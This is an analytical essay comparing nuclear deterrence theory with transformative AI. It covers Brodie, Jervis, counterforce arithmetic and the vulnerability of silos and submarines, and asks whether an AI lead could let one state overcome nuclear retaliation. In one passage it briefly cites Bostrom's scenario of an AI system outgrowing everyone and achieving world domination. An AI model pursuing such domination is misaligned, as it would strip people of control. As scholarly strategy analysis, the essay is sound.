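# The nuclear revolution as an analogy for transformative AI

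## What the theory of the nuclear revolution says

The theory of the nuclear revolution holds that once two states can each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other in return, neither can win a war between them, and much of what states used to do to get ahead of a rival becomes pointless. Bernard Brodie sketched the argument in 1946, a few months after Hiroshima, and Robert Jervis gave it its fullest form in 1989. Writers on AI strategy use it because it is the best-developed account of how one technology can change what power is worth, and they expect AI to do the same. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), notes that policy discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) routinely begin with the nuclear comparison,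 which he thinks is mostly misleading.

Transformative AI is AI that changes economies and societies as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

Strategists use the nuclear analogy in three ways. Some compare AI to the bomb, as a weapon that would give victory to whoever alone owned it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a possible "strategic monopoly" that would leave rivals subject to one state's will. A lead that large is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. Others worry that AI might undo the peace that nuclear weapons keep between great powers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points to AI-based intelligence work that could locate warheads and submarines, and the same worry appears in the title of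 the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). The third use is a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues modelled on nuclear deterrence. States would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. AI can hardly give one state victory over nuclear-armed rivals while they can still destroy its cities, so both the hope and the fear of an AI monopoly depend on AI being able to undo the nuclear balance. Judging whether it could requires examining the conditions under which the original theory holds.

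### Brodie's argument of 1946

Brodie's *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), a chapter of the book *The Absolute Weapon*, starts from the bombing campaigns of the Second World War. Bombers carrying TNT and incendiaries could already destroy a city, so Brodie thought the atomic bomb's main effect would be to "concentrate the violence in terms of time" rather than to make war more violent. Conventional bombing had done its damage over years, which gave the defender time to shoot down aircraft and build more of its own, but a future war might last a few days.

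A nuclear war would leave no time for the great industrial mobilisations that decided the Second World War, and Brodie expected superiority in raw materials to matter about as much as superiority in gold had in that war. Air defences that shot down nine in ten attacking planes would no longer be enough to save a country's cities. The February 1946 draft of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) describes a hypothetical raid in which 3,000 bombers, each carrying one atomic bomb, fly separately towards most of the 92 American cities of 100,000 people or more, against 9,000 alerted fighters. Brodie found it all too easy to imagine that few of the targets would survive.

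Facts like these led the scientists who had built the bomb to conclude that it favored the attacker. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, called it "a weapon for aggressors", with surprise and terror as intrinsic to it as the nuclei that split. Brodie replied that Oppenheimer was tacitly assuming the attacker need not fear retaliation. If the attacker must fear it, destroying the enemy's cities some hours or days before losing its own gains it very little. Brodie argued that even if the attacker won, it would suffer more physical destruction than any defeated nation in history, including Germany, and that no victory would be worth so much destruction.

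Deterrence means dissuading an attack by the prospect of retaliation. Brodie saw that retaliation need not be certain. A good chance of it is enough, or even the belief that there is a good chance: "The prediction is more important than the fact." It also matters little which side has more bombs, because the side with more would still suffer incalculable destruction. Brodie therefore wrote that the chief purpose of the American military establishment had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

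Brodie thought retaliation had to be organised, though that line, which later writers constantly quote, can make his argument sound more automatic than it was. He argued that the retaliatory force should be based on many widely scattered reservations, underground where possible, with its own communications and a commander who could act even if the supreme command was dead. Without such preparations, he thought, a country would invite attack.

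Brodie also warned against the idea that the bomb "makes war impossible" because it is so horrifying. Revulsion against war had probably never been deeper than in the 1930s, yet war came anyway because dictators and their general staffs believed they would lose little by aggression. Hitler had made bloodless gains by exploiting other countries' dread of fighting, and the bomb might encourage the same kind of blackmail, one fait accompli after another, until a war nobody wanted could no longer be avoided. Once fighting started, each side would fear that it was losing its chance to use the bomb. Brodie also raised a puzzle that strategists would argue over for the next forty years. Two nuclear powers might fight without using their bombs, but a fear of retaliation strong enough to prevent the bomb's use ought to be strong enough to prevent the war.

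### Jervis's premises

When Jervis published *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* in 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union each deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads. Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, in which four specialists reread the book after thirty years and Jervis answered them, is a good guide to its claims. The theory's first claim is that nobody can win an all-out nuclear war, and the rest explains why that is so and what should follow.

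The first of the theory's two premises is that nuclear weapons are immensely destructive. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, adds that it also matters that a nuclear state can destroy an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a state usually had to win the war before it could inflict the most harm it was capable of.

The other premise is that both sides have a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. This condition is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Jervis noted that owning nuclear weapons does not by itself create it. Austin Long, a contributor to Gavin's roundtable, reads Jervis as saying that the Soviet Union acquired a truly survivable force sometime between 1962 and 1972. On that reading, the premise did not hold for much of the early Cold War.

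### Why the larger arsenal buys no victory

Suppose state A has 6,000 warheads and state B has 2,000. These figures come from the 1946 draft, where Brodie argued that if 2,000 bombs could wreck either economy, a lead of 6,000 to 2,000 would have relatively small significance. Thermonuclear weapons lowered the number needed. Charles Glaser, in Gavin's roundtable, estimates that losing somewhere between tens and a few hundred targets (cities, industrial centres, critical hubs) would essentially bring down a modern society. Assume that there are 200 such targets, that each takes one warhead to destroy and, for simplicity, that every warhead that survives a first strike reaches its target.

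Now A attacks first with counterforce strikes, which target B's nuclear forces to disarm it or limit the damage it can do. The attack is very successful and destroys 85 percent of B's arsenal, but B still has 300 warheads. It fires 200 of them, and A ceases to exist as a functioning country. A may still have thousands of warheads, but it can use them only to destroy B, which it could have done before the war and which would not restore its own cities.

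If B owns N warheads and needs T of them to destroy A, then A must eliminate more than a fraction 1 − T/N of B's force to escape destruction. If T is 200, that fraction is 90 percent when B has 2,000 warheads, 95 percent when it has 4,000, and 98 percent when it has 10,000. The fraction does not depend on how many warheads A has. More warheads help A only if they let it destroy a larger share of B's, and having 12,000 instead of 6,000 does not help A destroy a submarine it cannot find. Even exceeding the threshold would not give A a victory, because if it destroyed 91 percent of B's 2,000 warheads, the remaining 180 would still land on A.

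Some Cold War strategists, including Paul Nitze and Colin Gray, held that a state could meaningfully win a nuclear war by coming out of it in better shape than its enemy. Jervis answered that this standard leaves out how the state's losses compare with what it was fighting for. A state could end up better off than its enemy and still bitterly regret having fought.

This is the nuclear stalemate, in which neither side can win an all-out war, whatever the balance of weapons. The stalemate depends on the share of B's force that survives a first strike. Glaser gives two reasons to expect that share to stay large enough when both states are rich and technically able: warheads are cheap for them, and a retaliator can spread its warheads over several kinds of launcher, some of them mobile. Both reasons depend on technology, so better sensors or missile defences could in principle weaken them.

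### What the theory predicts

Jervis reasoned that if neither side can win, there should be peace between the superpowers, crises should be rare, and neither side should press a bargaining advantage to the limit. The status quo should also be fairly easy to maintain, and who gets their way in a dispute should have little to do with who has more weapons, nuclear or conventional.

It is not obvious why MAD should favor the defender of the status quo over the challenger, since war would be suicide for both. Jervis's answer, restated in Gavin's roundtable, is that the defender usually cares more about keeping what it has than the challenger cares about getting it. The challenger also has to start the crisis, and the defender has another reason to resist even a modest demand, because more may follow. All this was true before 1945, but a state with a strong enough army could then override an opponent's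 greater resolve, which it cannot do under MAD.

The theory also implies that MAD should ease the security dilemma in peacetime. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond, so two states with purely defensive aims can end up in an arms race. Under MAD, if A adds a thousand warheads and B can still retaliate, B doesn't need to respond. *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of recent books on the subject, describes further implications. Allies and strategic territory matter less because they no longer decide the outcome of a great war. A rival's faster economic growth also matters less, which removes an old motive for preventive action, the use of force to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Green, who attacks the theory in *The Revolution that Failed*, summarizes it as the claim that MAD "drains all of the competition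 out of the international system".

How far these predictions apply beyond the two superpowers is less settled. Fearon applies the theory to North Korea, which has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Now it is quite secure against invasion, despite the thousands of extra warheads in the American arsenal. Glaser, more cautious, argues that North Korea may lack the assured ability to destroy the United States. Where one side lacks that ability, missile defences and counterforce might make sense and superior force might bring some bargaining advantage, though at great risk. The two positions can be reconciled, because Brodie's "good chance" of retaliation is enough to deter an invasion, while the full list of Jervis's predictions requires both states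 to be sure they can retaliate.

### A condition, not a policy

Jervis's best-known sentence is "MAD is a fact, not a policy." The acronym began as an insult around 1970, when Don Brennan, an advocate of missile defence, used it to suggest that anyone who arranged for mutual destruction must be insane. His charge assumes that somebody chose the arrangement and could choose otherwise, which Jervis denies.

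Jervis thought people used the term "mutual assured destruction" (MAD) for several different things. Critics used it for a plan to answer any aggression by firing everything at the enemy's cities, which he considered a caricature of what governments intended. Some writers used it to warn that leaders who try to keep a nuclear war limited may fail, because of broken equipment or human emotion. Others concluded that nuclear weapons can deter only nuclear weapons, so protecting allies would take large conventional armies. Jervis rejected that conclusion. He argued that before a war, leaders who know that all-out destruction is possible will be careful, whatever their war plans say. A government that renounces MAD, or buys accurate missiles and aims them all at silos, still lives under it if the other side can destroy its cities after being hit.

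### Deterring with a threat nobody would carry out

If a deliberate nuclear attack on a state that can retaliate is suicide, then threatening one is not very believable, and it is hard to see how the threat deters anything short of an attack on one's own homeland. This problem was acute in West Berlin during the Cold War. The United States had promised to defend the city, a Western enclave about a hundred miles inside East Germany, but could not hold it with conventional forces.

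Schelling took up the problem in a paper that President Kennedy read in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. According to Gavin, Schelling dismissed an early threat of full-scale nuclear war as neither wise nor credible, and saw little point in using nuclear weapons to win battles around the city. The purpose of any nuclear use would be to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy". This could work without either government choosing annihilation, as long as both knew that events might get out of hand through a misread signal or a panicked commander. Schelling (1980) calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance", the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict*.

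Even a small risk of all-out war can deter an attack. For example, suppose a state values a disputed city at 1 and the survival of its own society at 1,000. Trying to seize the city isn't worth it if the attempt carries more than about a one-in-a-thousand risk of all-out war. The defender can therefore deter the attack without promising to start a war that would destroy it. A fight over the city only has to carry some such risk, whether the defender creates that risk deliberately or simply can't prevent it.

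Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger party can win even if it cares less. Under MAD, it becomes an auction in which states bid with their willingness to run nuclear risks, and the side with more at stake can keep bidding even after its army has lost. This explains well why resolve matters so much, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise of peace. As *Just Like Yesterday?* points out, the chance of war goes up if both sides bid at once. It is also unclear why defenders should need to take risks at all if they really have the advantage in resolve. Schelling's proposal for a limited strike as a signal had the same weakness, since Gavin notes that Soviet leaders might have taken the strike for the start of a general war and responded accordingly.

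### The stability-instability paradox

Brodie could not see how two nuclear powers could fear the bomb enough not to use it and still go to war. Glenn Snyder, a deterrence theorist, later explained how they could with the stability-instability paradox, which holds that, other things being equal, the less likely a conventional war is to turn nuclear, the safer it is to start one. Perfect stability at the nuclear level would leave the Soviet Union free to use its tanks in Europe, confident that no American president would accept the destruction of the United States to defend West Germany.

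Jervis accepted the logic but denied that the extreme case could ever occur, because the chance of escalation is never zero. A losing side might launch a few weapons on purpose, or some might go off by accident, and either could lead to all-out war. That war would be so destructive that even a small chance of it makes any conventional attack dangerous. Thirty years later, Jervis wrote in Gavin's roundtable that the possibility of inadvertent war was "not a bug, but a necessary feature" of protecting allies. He added that the fear of war stabilises only while the probability of war stays fairly low and neither side has much to gain by striking first.

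This peace is less comfortable than the list of predictions suggests, because it relies on a danger that nobody fully controls. American analysts used the extreme version of the paradox to argue for a renewed drive for nuclear superiority and for large conventional build-ups by NATO in Europe. Glaser thinks Jervis went a little too far in discounting conventional forces, which can be worth having under a range of conditions, but agrees with his central point about the risk of escalation. Jervis concluded that pursuing military advantage at every level was both unnecessary and dangerous, but American governments continued to pursue it.

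## Why critics doubt that nuclear stalemate is stable

A group of recent critics start from the persistence of that pursuit. Brendan Green, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, Mark Bell, and Francis Gavin all published books in 2020 or 2021 arguing that nuclear states don't behave as the theory says they should. One objection in these books is that states went on competing as if somebody could still win a nuclear war. Another is that technology might change enough in twenty years that an arsenal able to survive a first strike today no longer could. These objections are separate, because leaders might race foolishly even when the stalemate is secure, and new technology might weaken a stalemate without any race.

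### The competition that never stopped

Under the theory, a government has little reason to buy weapons that destroy missile silos or shoot down missiles, but American presidents wanted both. Nina Tannenwald, a contributor to Gavin's roundtable on Jervis, points out that Nixon believed in the advantages of nuclear superiority and that Reagan hoped missile defence would end American vulnerability. In 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which had codified mutual vulnerability.

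Green looked for an explanation in declassified records from 1969 to 1979, a decade usually remembered for détente, and found that even arms control was a way of competing. In Scott Sagan's summary, from a roundtable on Green's book, American officials feared that a democracy would lose a race in numbers against the Soviet command economy. They therefore negotiated limits on the size of arsenals but kept their freedom to improve quality, where they were ahead, with cruise missiles and missiles that carried several independently aimed warheads.

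Soviet behaviour is harder still for the theory to explain. Austin Long argues in Gavin's roundtable that the Soviet Union, despite its many nuclear weapons, felt deeply insecure from about 1979 to 1989 because its leaders doubted they could retaliate. In the 1980s a senior adviser to the Soviet defence ministry estimated that the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, could hit 80 enemy targets after an American attack, and perhaps 150 by 2000. The ministry had calculated that they needed to hit 200. The Communist Party also had no settled line of succession, and when Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, officers worried about who had the authority to order a launch. A secret American review, declassified in 2015, judged that the Soviet force of the late 1970s had been "highly vulnerable to a US surprise attack", even though it had over 7,000 strategic weapons.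 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, saw no quick remedy, and said that American children played with computers while some offices in his own ministry had none.

These documents are better evidence of fear than of weakness. Losing eighty targets would have made for by far the worst day in American history, and it falls within Glaser's range for what would bring down a modern society. The estimate also leaves out Soviet submarines. Still, Jervis's predictions of calm depend on both governments trusting their own forces, and the Soviet government did not. General Secretary Yuri Andropov ordered the KGB to watch for signs of a surprise attack. Americans feared a Soviet surprise attack at much the same time, and *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) traces that fear to the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s.

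India and Pakistan are the other standard counterexample. They fought the Kargil War in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, and a further crisis in 2019 led some analysts to think that both had adopted deliberate escalation as a strategy. *Just Like Yesterday?* describes Bell's view that a more robust nuclear posture emboldened Pakistan before Kargil. Bell argues more generally that nuclear weapons make it easier for states to pursue goals they already had. Yet Pakistan has made no progress toward taking Kashmir, and it isn't clear that either country could have destroyed the other after absorbing a first strike. Glaser says their relationship might *become* one of mutual vulnerability. Kargil is strong evidence that owning nuclear weapons doesn't by itself prevent war, but Jervis never claimed that it does.

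### Confused leaders or prudent ones

Jervis knew that governments were ignoring the theory. He blamed "conventionalization", leaders' habit of thinking about nuclear weapons with tools from the pre-nuclear world. American war planning, for example, was still based on destroying as much of the enemy's striking force as possible, which makes sense in a conventional war but would not save the attacker's cities in a nuclear one. Such ideas can also persist among people who doubt them. An American planner might think nuclear superiority useless in battle but still want it, because the Soviets might expect the United States to back down if it felt behind.

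The critics reply that leaders had sound strategic reasons, since they could not be sure that their forces would survive or that the enemy accepted the stalemate. A 1975 American intelligence estimate, which Green quotes, judged that Soviet leaders probably expected civil defence to preserve a political and economic cadre through a nuclear war. The United States also had to reassure its allies, and Gavin doubts that many of them would have believed its promise of protection if it had settled for parity. Jasen Castillo, another reviewer in the roundtable on Green's book, remembers that when Donald Rumsfeld asked the theory's defenders, "And what if you are wrong about the power of MAD?", he won over much of his Chicago audience.

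The prudent statesmen Green describes were not fully in charge, however. A 1974 directive called for war plans that could spare Soviet cities at first, to give Moscow a reason to spare American ones. In the 1980s, Sagan recounts, officials discovered that the military's targeting staff had defined "city" in a way that would have left every Soviet city obliterated even if the president had ordered them spared. It is hard to see that definition as a rational hedge against uncertainty.

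Sagan also thinks Green chose the wrong test, because Jervis, Glaser and their fellow theorist Kenneth Waltz were telling governments what they ought to do and knew that governments weren't following their advice. This defence doesn't cover Jervis's predictions that crises would be rare and the status quo easy to keep, which could still be wrong.

Castillo asks what the United States would have gained by winning the race. Green persuaded him that the country might have escaped assured destruction late in the Cold War, but even studies of limited attacks projected tens of millions of casualties on each side. Castillo calls this condition "mutually assured retaliation" and thinks it could be more dangerous in a crisis than MAD. Striking first is futile under MAD, but once it could save some of a country's cities, both sides have a reason to strike first.

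### How silos became vulnerable

Whether the arms racing made sense depends a good deal on the technology. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that rivalry remains logical in the nuclear age because "stalemate is reversible". If a rival might one day disarm you, its wealth, allies and research matter again.

States protect their arsenals in three ways, which Lieber and Press set out in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). Hardening means putting weapons in reinforced silos and bunkers. Concealment means moving and hiding them, at sea or on roads. Redundancy means having many weapons of several kinds, so that no single failure or attack can eliminate them all. Arms reductions since the Cold War have reduced redundancy, and hardening has become less effective mainly because missile guidance has improved. A silo can withstand a nuclear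 explosion nearby but not one very close. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017, because of better missile guidance and more precise measurement of the submarine's position at launch.

Suppose a state has 200 silos and an attacker sends n warheads at each. If each warhead independently destroys its target with probability p, the expected number of surviving silos is 200 × (1 − p)ⁿ. In *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), Lieber and Press put p at 54 percent for the largest warhead on the best American land-based missile of 1985, and at roughly 80 percent for the most effective submarine warhead.

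| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Survivors, one warhead per silo | Survivors, two warheads per silo |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (submarine, 1985) | 182 | 166 |
| 54% (land-based, 1985) | 92 | 42 |
| 80% (submarine, lower recent estimate) | 40 | 8 |
| 90% (submarine, higher recent estimate) | 20 | 2 |

A second warhead matters greatly once the first is accurate, but for decades planners doubted that they could send more than two at a silo. Warheads that arrive within three to five seconds of each other can destroy one another. An explosion near the ground also raises a cloud of debris within about eight seconds, and even small particles will wreck a warhead flying through it. A near miss therefore shielded the silo from later shots. Accurate warheads almost never miss in this way. They either work or malfunction, and a missile that fails in flight raises no dust over the target. This also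 makes it more reasonable to assume that warheads fail independently, though a design flaw common to every missile of one type would still break that assumption.

Lieber and Press conclude that a strike by land-based missiles in 2018 could destroy all 200 silos with two warheads aimed at each. But they give each warhead about a 75 percent chance of destroying its silo, so if warheads fail independently, 12 or 13 silos would survive on average. Destroying all of them would require something more, perhaps the rapid reprogramming they describe, in which crews detect a failed missile and assign its target to a spare.

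### Weapons that move and hide

The silo calculation covers only weapons at fixed, known locations. In a 2018 exchange of letters with Lieber and Press, the physicist Saperstein objected that they had not shown a serious threat to missile submarines. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT added that only the United States and Russia then kept a significant fraction of their weapons in silos. Governments had known for decades that silos were vulnerable, which is one reason they also bought submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. Lieber and Press answered that many mobile missiles and aircraft still sit in hardened shelters and are controlled from hardened command posts.

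The calculation also assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the attack arrives. A state with early-warning satellites or radars can launch before then, but von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, considers this dangerous. In 1983 the Soviet warning system reported sunlight reflecting off clouds as American missiles, and in 1995 the Russian system reported a scientific rocket launched off Norway as a missile from a submarine. Relying on early launch can still deter an attack, but it makes a mistaken launch more likely.

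Lieber and Press's evidence that mobile launchers are vulnerable comes mainly from North Korea. They calculate that radar satellites could image the roads around its missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and that drones could watch the whole road network indefinitely. They concede in a footnote that the results don't apply directly to countries as large as Russia or China, as Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88*. Carr and MacDonald complain that Lieber and Press list the improvements available to the side searching for missiles but don't properly compare them with what the hiding side can do, such as jamming sensors or attacking satellites.

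The evidence on submarines is the thinnest, since secrecy covers both the boats and the means of finding them. Lieber and Press rely on the Cold War, when the United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas reply in *Correspondence* (2019) that this doesn't show American submarines to be vulnerable. They argue that showing this would first require an estimate of the greatest distance at which a pursuer could hear one, which Lieber and Press never give. That distance depends on the submarine's noise and on physical limits that better computers cannot remove. This is a good objection, but it applies only to American submarines. A stalemate requires nuclear forces on both sides that can survive an attack, and Russian and Chinese submarines have to hide from the country with the best anti-submarine forces.

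### How much survival is enough

Even a fairly successful search might leave the attacker in a hopeless position, because Glaser estimates that retaliation needs so few weapons. Suppose the state with 200 silos also has 100 mobile missiles, and the attacker destroys 80 of them along with 198 of the silos. The victim still has 22 missiles, and some may carry several warheads. If it buys another 100 mobile missiles and the attacker still finds four in five, it has 42 left. Extra silos would add few survivors, but the attacker would need two more warheads for each.

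Lieber and Press accept that countries with considerable resources can keep their forces survivable, "albeit with considerable cost and effort". The disagreement about great powers is therefore mostly about how much effort survivability will take. Poorer states are more vulnerable because they may be unable to add launchers as fast as a rich rival adds sensors.

Lieber and Press expect states that see a way out of stalemate to target their rivals' weapons, as states always have. Glaser answers in Gavin's roundtable that a state could instead spend its money on protecting its own forces. If it would still be open to devastating retaliation, a partial ability to disarm its rival might add little to its bargaining power and provoke considerable hostility. This seems like good advice, but it may be hard to follow. As Lieber and Press wrote in their reply to Saperstein, the United States will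 develop better sensors and precision weapons for conventional wars in any case, and those also threaten nuclear arsenals. A rival therefore cannot easily tell whether the United States is holding back or preparing to disarm it.

Specialists still disagree about how new technology will affect the stalemate. Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, introduces a set of studies on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence. Overall, the studies find that American prospects for limiting the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining". Trinkunas and Lin (2026) are more worried. They write that emerging technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, which would create incentives to strike first.

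### What the critics concede

The critics all accept that nuclear weapons have made major war between their owners less likely. The Correlates of War project, a widely used dataset on conflict, counts Kargil as the only war between two nuclear powers, and India was careful not to widen it, probably in part because it feared nuclear use. *Just Like Yesterday?* also notes that Britain and France have behaved much more as the theory expects than the United States has. Much of the competition may therefore come from American ambitions, such as protecting distant allies and stopping other countries from getting the bomb. Gavin gives a strategic reason for trying to stop them, which is that other countries' deterrents limit what the United States can do.

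No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which Tannenwald calls the single most important fact of the nuclear age. This is weaker evidence for stalemate than it seems, because non-use also held in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had no secure second strike. Ludvik finds that no past crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of disarming it ended in a disarming strike, and he credits conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography. Tannenwald emphasises a taboo against nuclear use, and von Hippel, with the false alarms in mind, suspects luck. If caution has several sources, some of it might remain even if arsenals became vulnerable to a disarming strike, though nobody has observed what happens after a great power discovers that its rival could disarm it.

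Jervis wrote that a shield able to protect a society from nuclear attack was "impossible in this century if not forever". Glaser notices how much depends on "if not forever". If stalemate between great powers is permanent, a state can largely ignore its rival's new weapons, but if it lasts only as long as each side keeps answering the other's improvements, states have to keep competing to preserve it. Long's history and Glaser's defence of the theory both fit the second view better. On that view, a rich and capable state can preserve its deterrent for a very long time if it sees the threat coming and has time to respond.

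## Could AI give one state a decisive advantage over nuclear rivals?

A large enough lead in AI might take away that time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and otherwise, that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination". He had in mind an AI system that outgrows everyone else, but strategists also apply the term to states. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps including safety from any present or future attack. A state doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage if a rival can still destroy its cities.

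In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, found it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months of rapid progress might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. He also thought the resulting military advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote both remarks and lay out what has to happen for them to hold. AI has to take over much of AI research, so that progress no longer waits for human experts. The leader's advantage then has to grow, and the leader has to turn it into military power. Finally, its rivals have to be unable to stop this by catching up, sabotaging the leader or threatening to use the weapons they already have.

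A lead of a few months could become a huge lead in capability if AI speeds up research. Suppose the rival follows the same path as the leader, always three months behind, and treat capability as a single number. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 19 percent ahead. If it doubles every month, the same three months make the leader eight times as capable. But the rival can design whatever the leader can three months later, so the leader has to build and use its new weapons in roughly that time or slow the rival down.

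### Evidence on present leads

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of AI taking over AI research are arguably already visible, because coding agents now play a crucial role in building new AI systems. This is evidence that AI helps with the research, but it doesn't show how much faster the research goes, and Aschenbrenner's argument needs a very large acceleration.

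The American lead is clearer in computing power. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, notes that American companies and their partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands produce most of the world's advanced AI hardware, though China's share may grow. But a rival with better algorithms can do more with fewer chips, and turning computing power into military power takes several more steps.

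### What the atomic monopoly bought

The United States once had a lead of roughly this kind. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale calls the early Cold War a close analogue to being first to superintelligence, since for a time only the United States had practical atomic weapons. The monopoly lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but it gave the United States surprisingly little leverage. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air until he lifted the blockade.

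The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet bomb programme. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that one explanation for the plan's failure is that Moscow saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. The bomb may have kept Stalin from going further in Europe, but there is no way to test this.

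American leaders held back partly by choice. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that they didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union and didn't want to start another war. Even so, as Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts, Americans seriously discussed building up the arsenal and then using it as a threat.

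The United States had few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly, and the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its army and a very large part of its territory. The monopoly therefore probably didn't give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, whereas superintelligence might give a state a much greater advantage. The case is better evidence that a leading state may show restraint, though a rival would be unwise to rely on that for its survival.

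In 1946, Brodie expected an open nuclear monopoly to be brief, with other powers able to make bombs in quantity within five to ten years. He thought a concealed monopoly would be disastrous. The American monopoly was open and lasted four years, and Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

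However, an AI lead might be partly hidden. Winter-Levy pointed out that other states would notice if the United States filled the oceans with sensors or built a huge missile shield. They might not notice if it used better AI to analyse intelligence it already collects.

### A weapon or a general-purpose technology

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues against the analogy mainly on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across the whole economy, rather than a weapon. AI also has no ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium that a few states can withhold from the rest. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, and Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make them. Having even one old nuclear weapon changes a state's position, whereas AI's value rises gradually with its performance.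 Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be an exception and give its creator a lasting advantage, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

General-purpose technologies also spread slowly. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb such a technology often matters more than its ability to invent it. Fearon makes a similar point about weapons in Kreps and colleagues. Even if AI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, someone would still have to build factories and production lines, and an army would have to make thousands of further decisions before it could use the drones in combat.

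Private companies lead AI development. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and that in 2025 the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons sees one useful parallel between an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company, who can make a momentous decision to release a model. But a released model does its harm later, when people misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of such a release. A firm that sells its best system around the world is also poorly placed to preserve a national monopoly, unless its government takes control.

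Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, replies that critics of the analogy put too much weight on these differences. Finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson, and deterrence theory provides concepts for describing exactly how the two cases differ. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not support the inference from the bomb that the first state to reach superintelligence will dominate the others.

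The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is strongest against the claim that a lead in AI would immediately become military power. The lead could still do so more slowly, because a technology that helps with every kind of research will also help with research on finding submarines.

### Finding hidden forces

A leader that manages the conversion still faces retaliation. Winter-Levy and Lalwani discuss three ways to defeat it: destroying the rival's whole arsenal at once, disabling the systems it uses to order a launch, or shooting down what it fires.

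Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage over its nuclear rivals. They think he could be right but call the claim "far from obvious". They argue that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and that if AGI breaks deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins.

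Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, goes further in a June 2026 AI Frontiers article. He argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, so navies have to listen for them, which is getting harder as submarines become quieter and the oceans noisier. Winter-Levy said nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide. Pimpale suggests looking for them from space. In some conditions a moving submarine leaves a wake that radar satellites can detect, and satellite lasers might reach 200 metres down in clear weather. These methods would give only glimpses, so underwater drones would have to track the submarines. Winter-Levy thinks this would take an enormous number of drones,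 since most have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their position.

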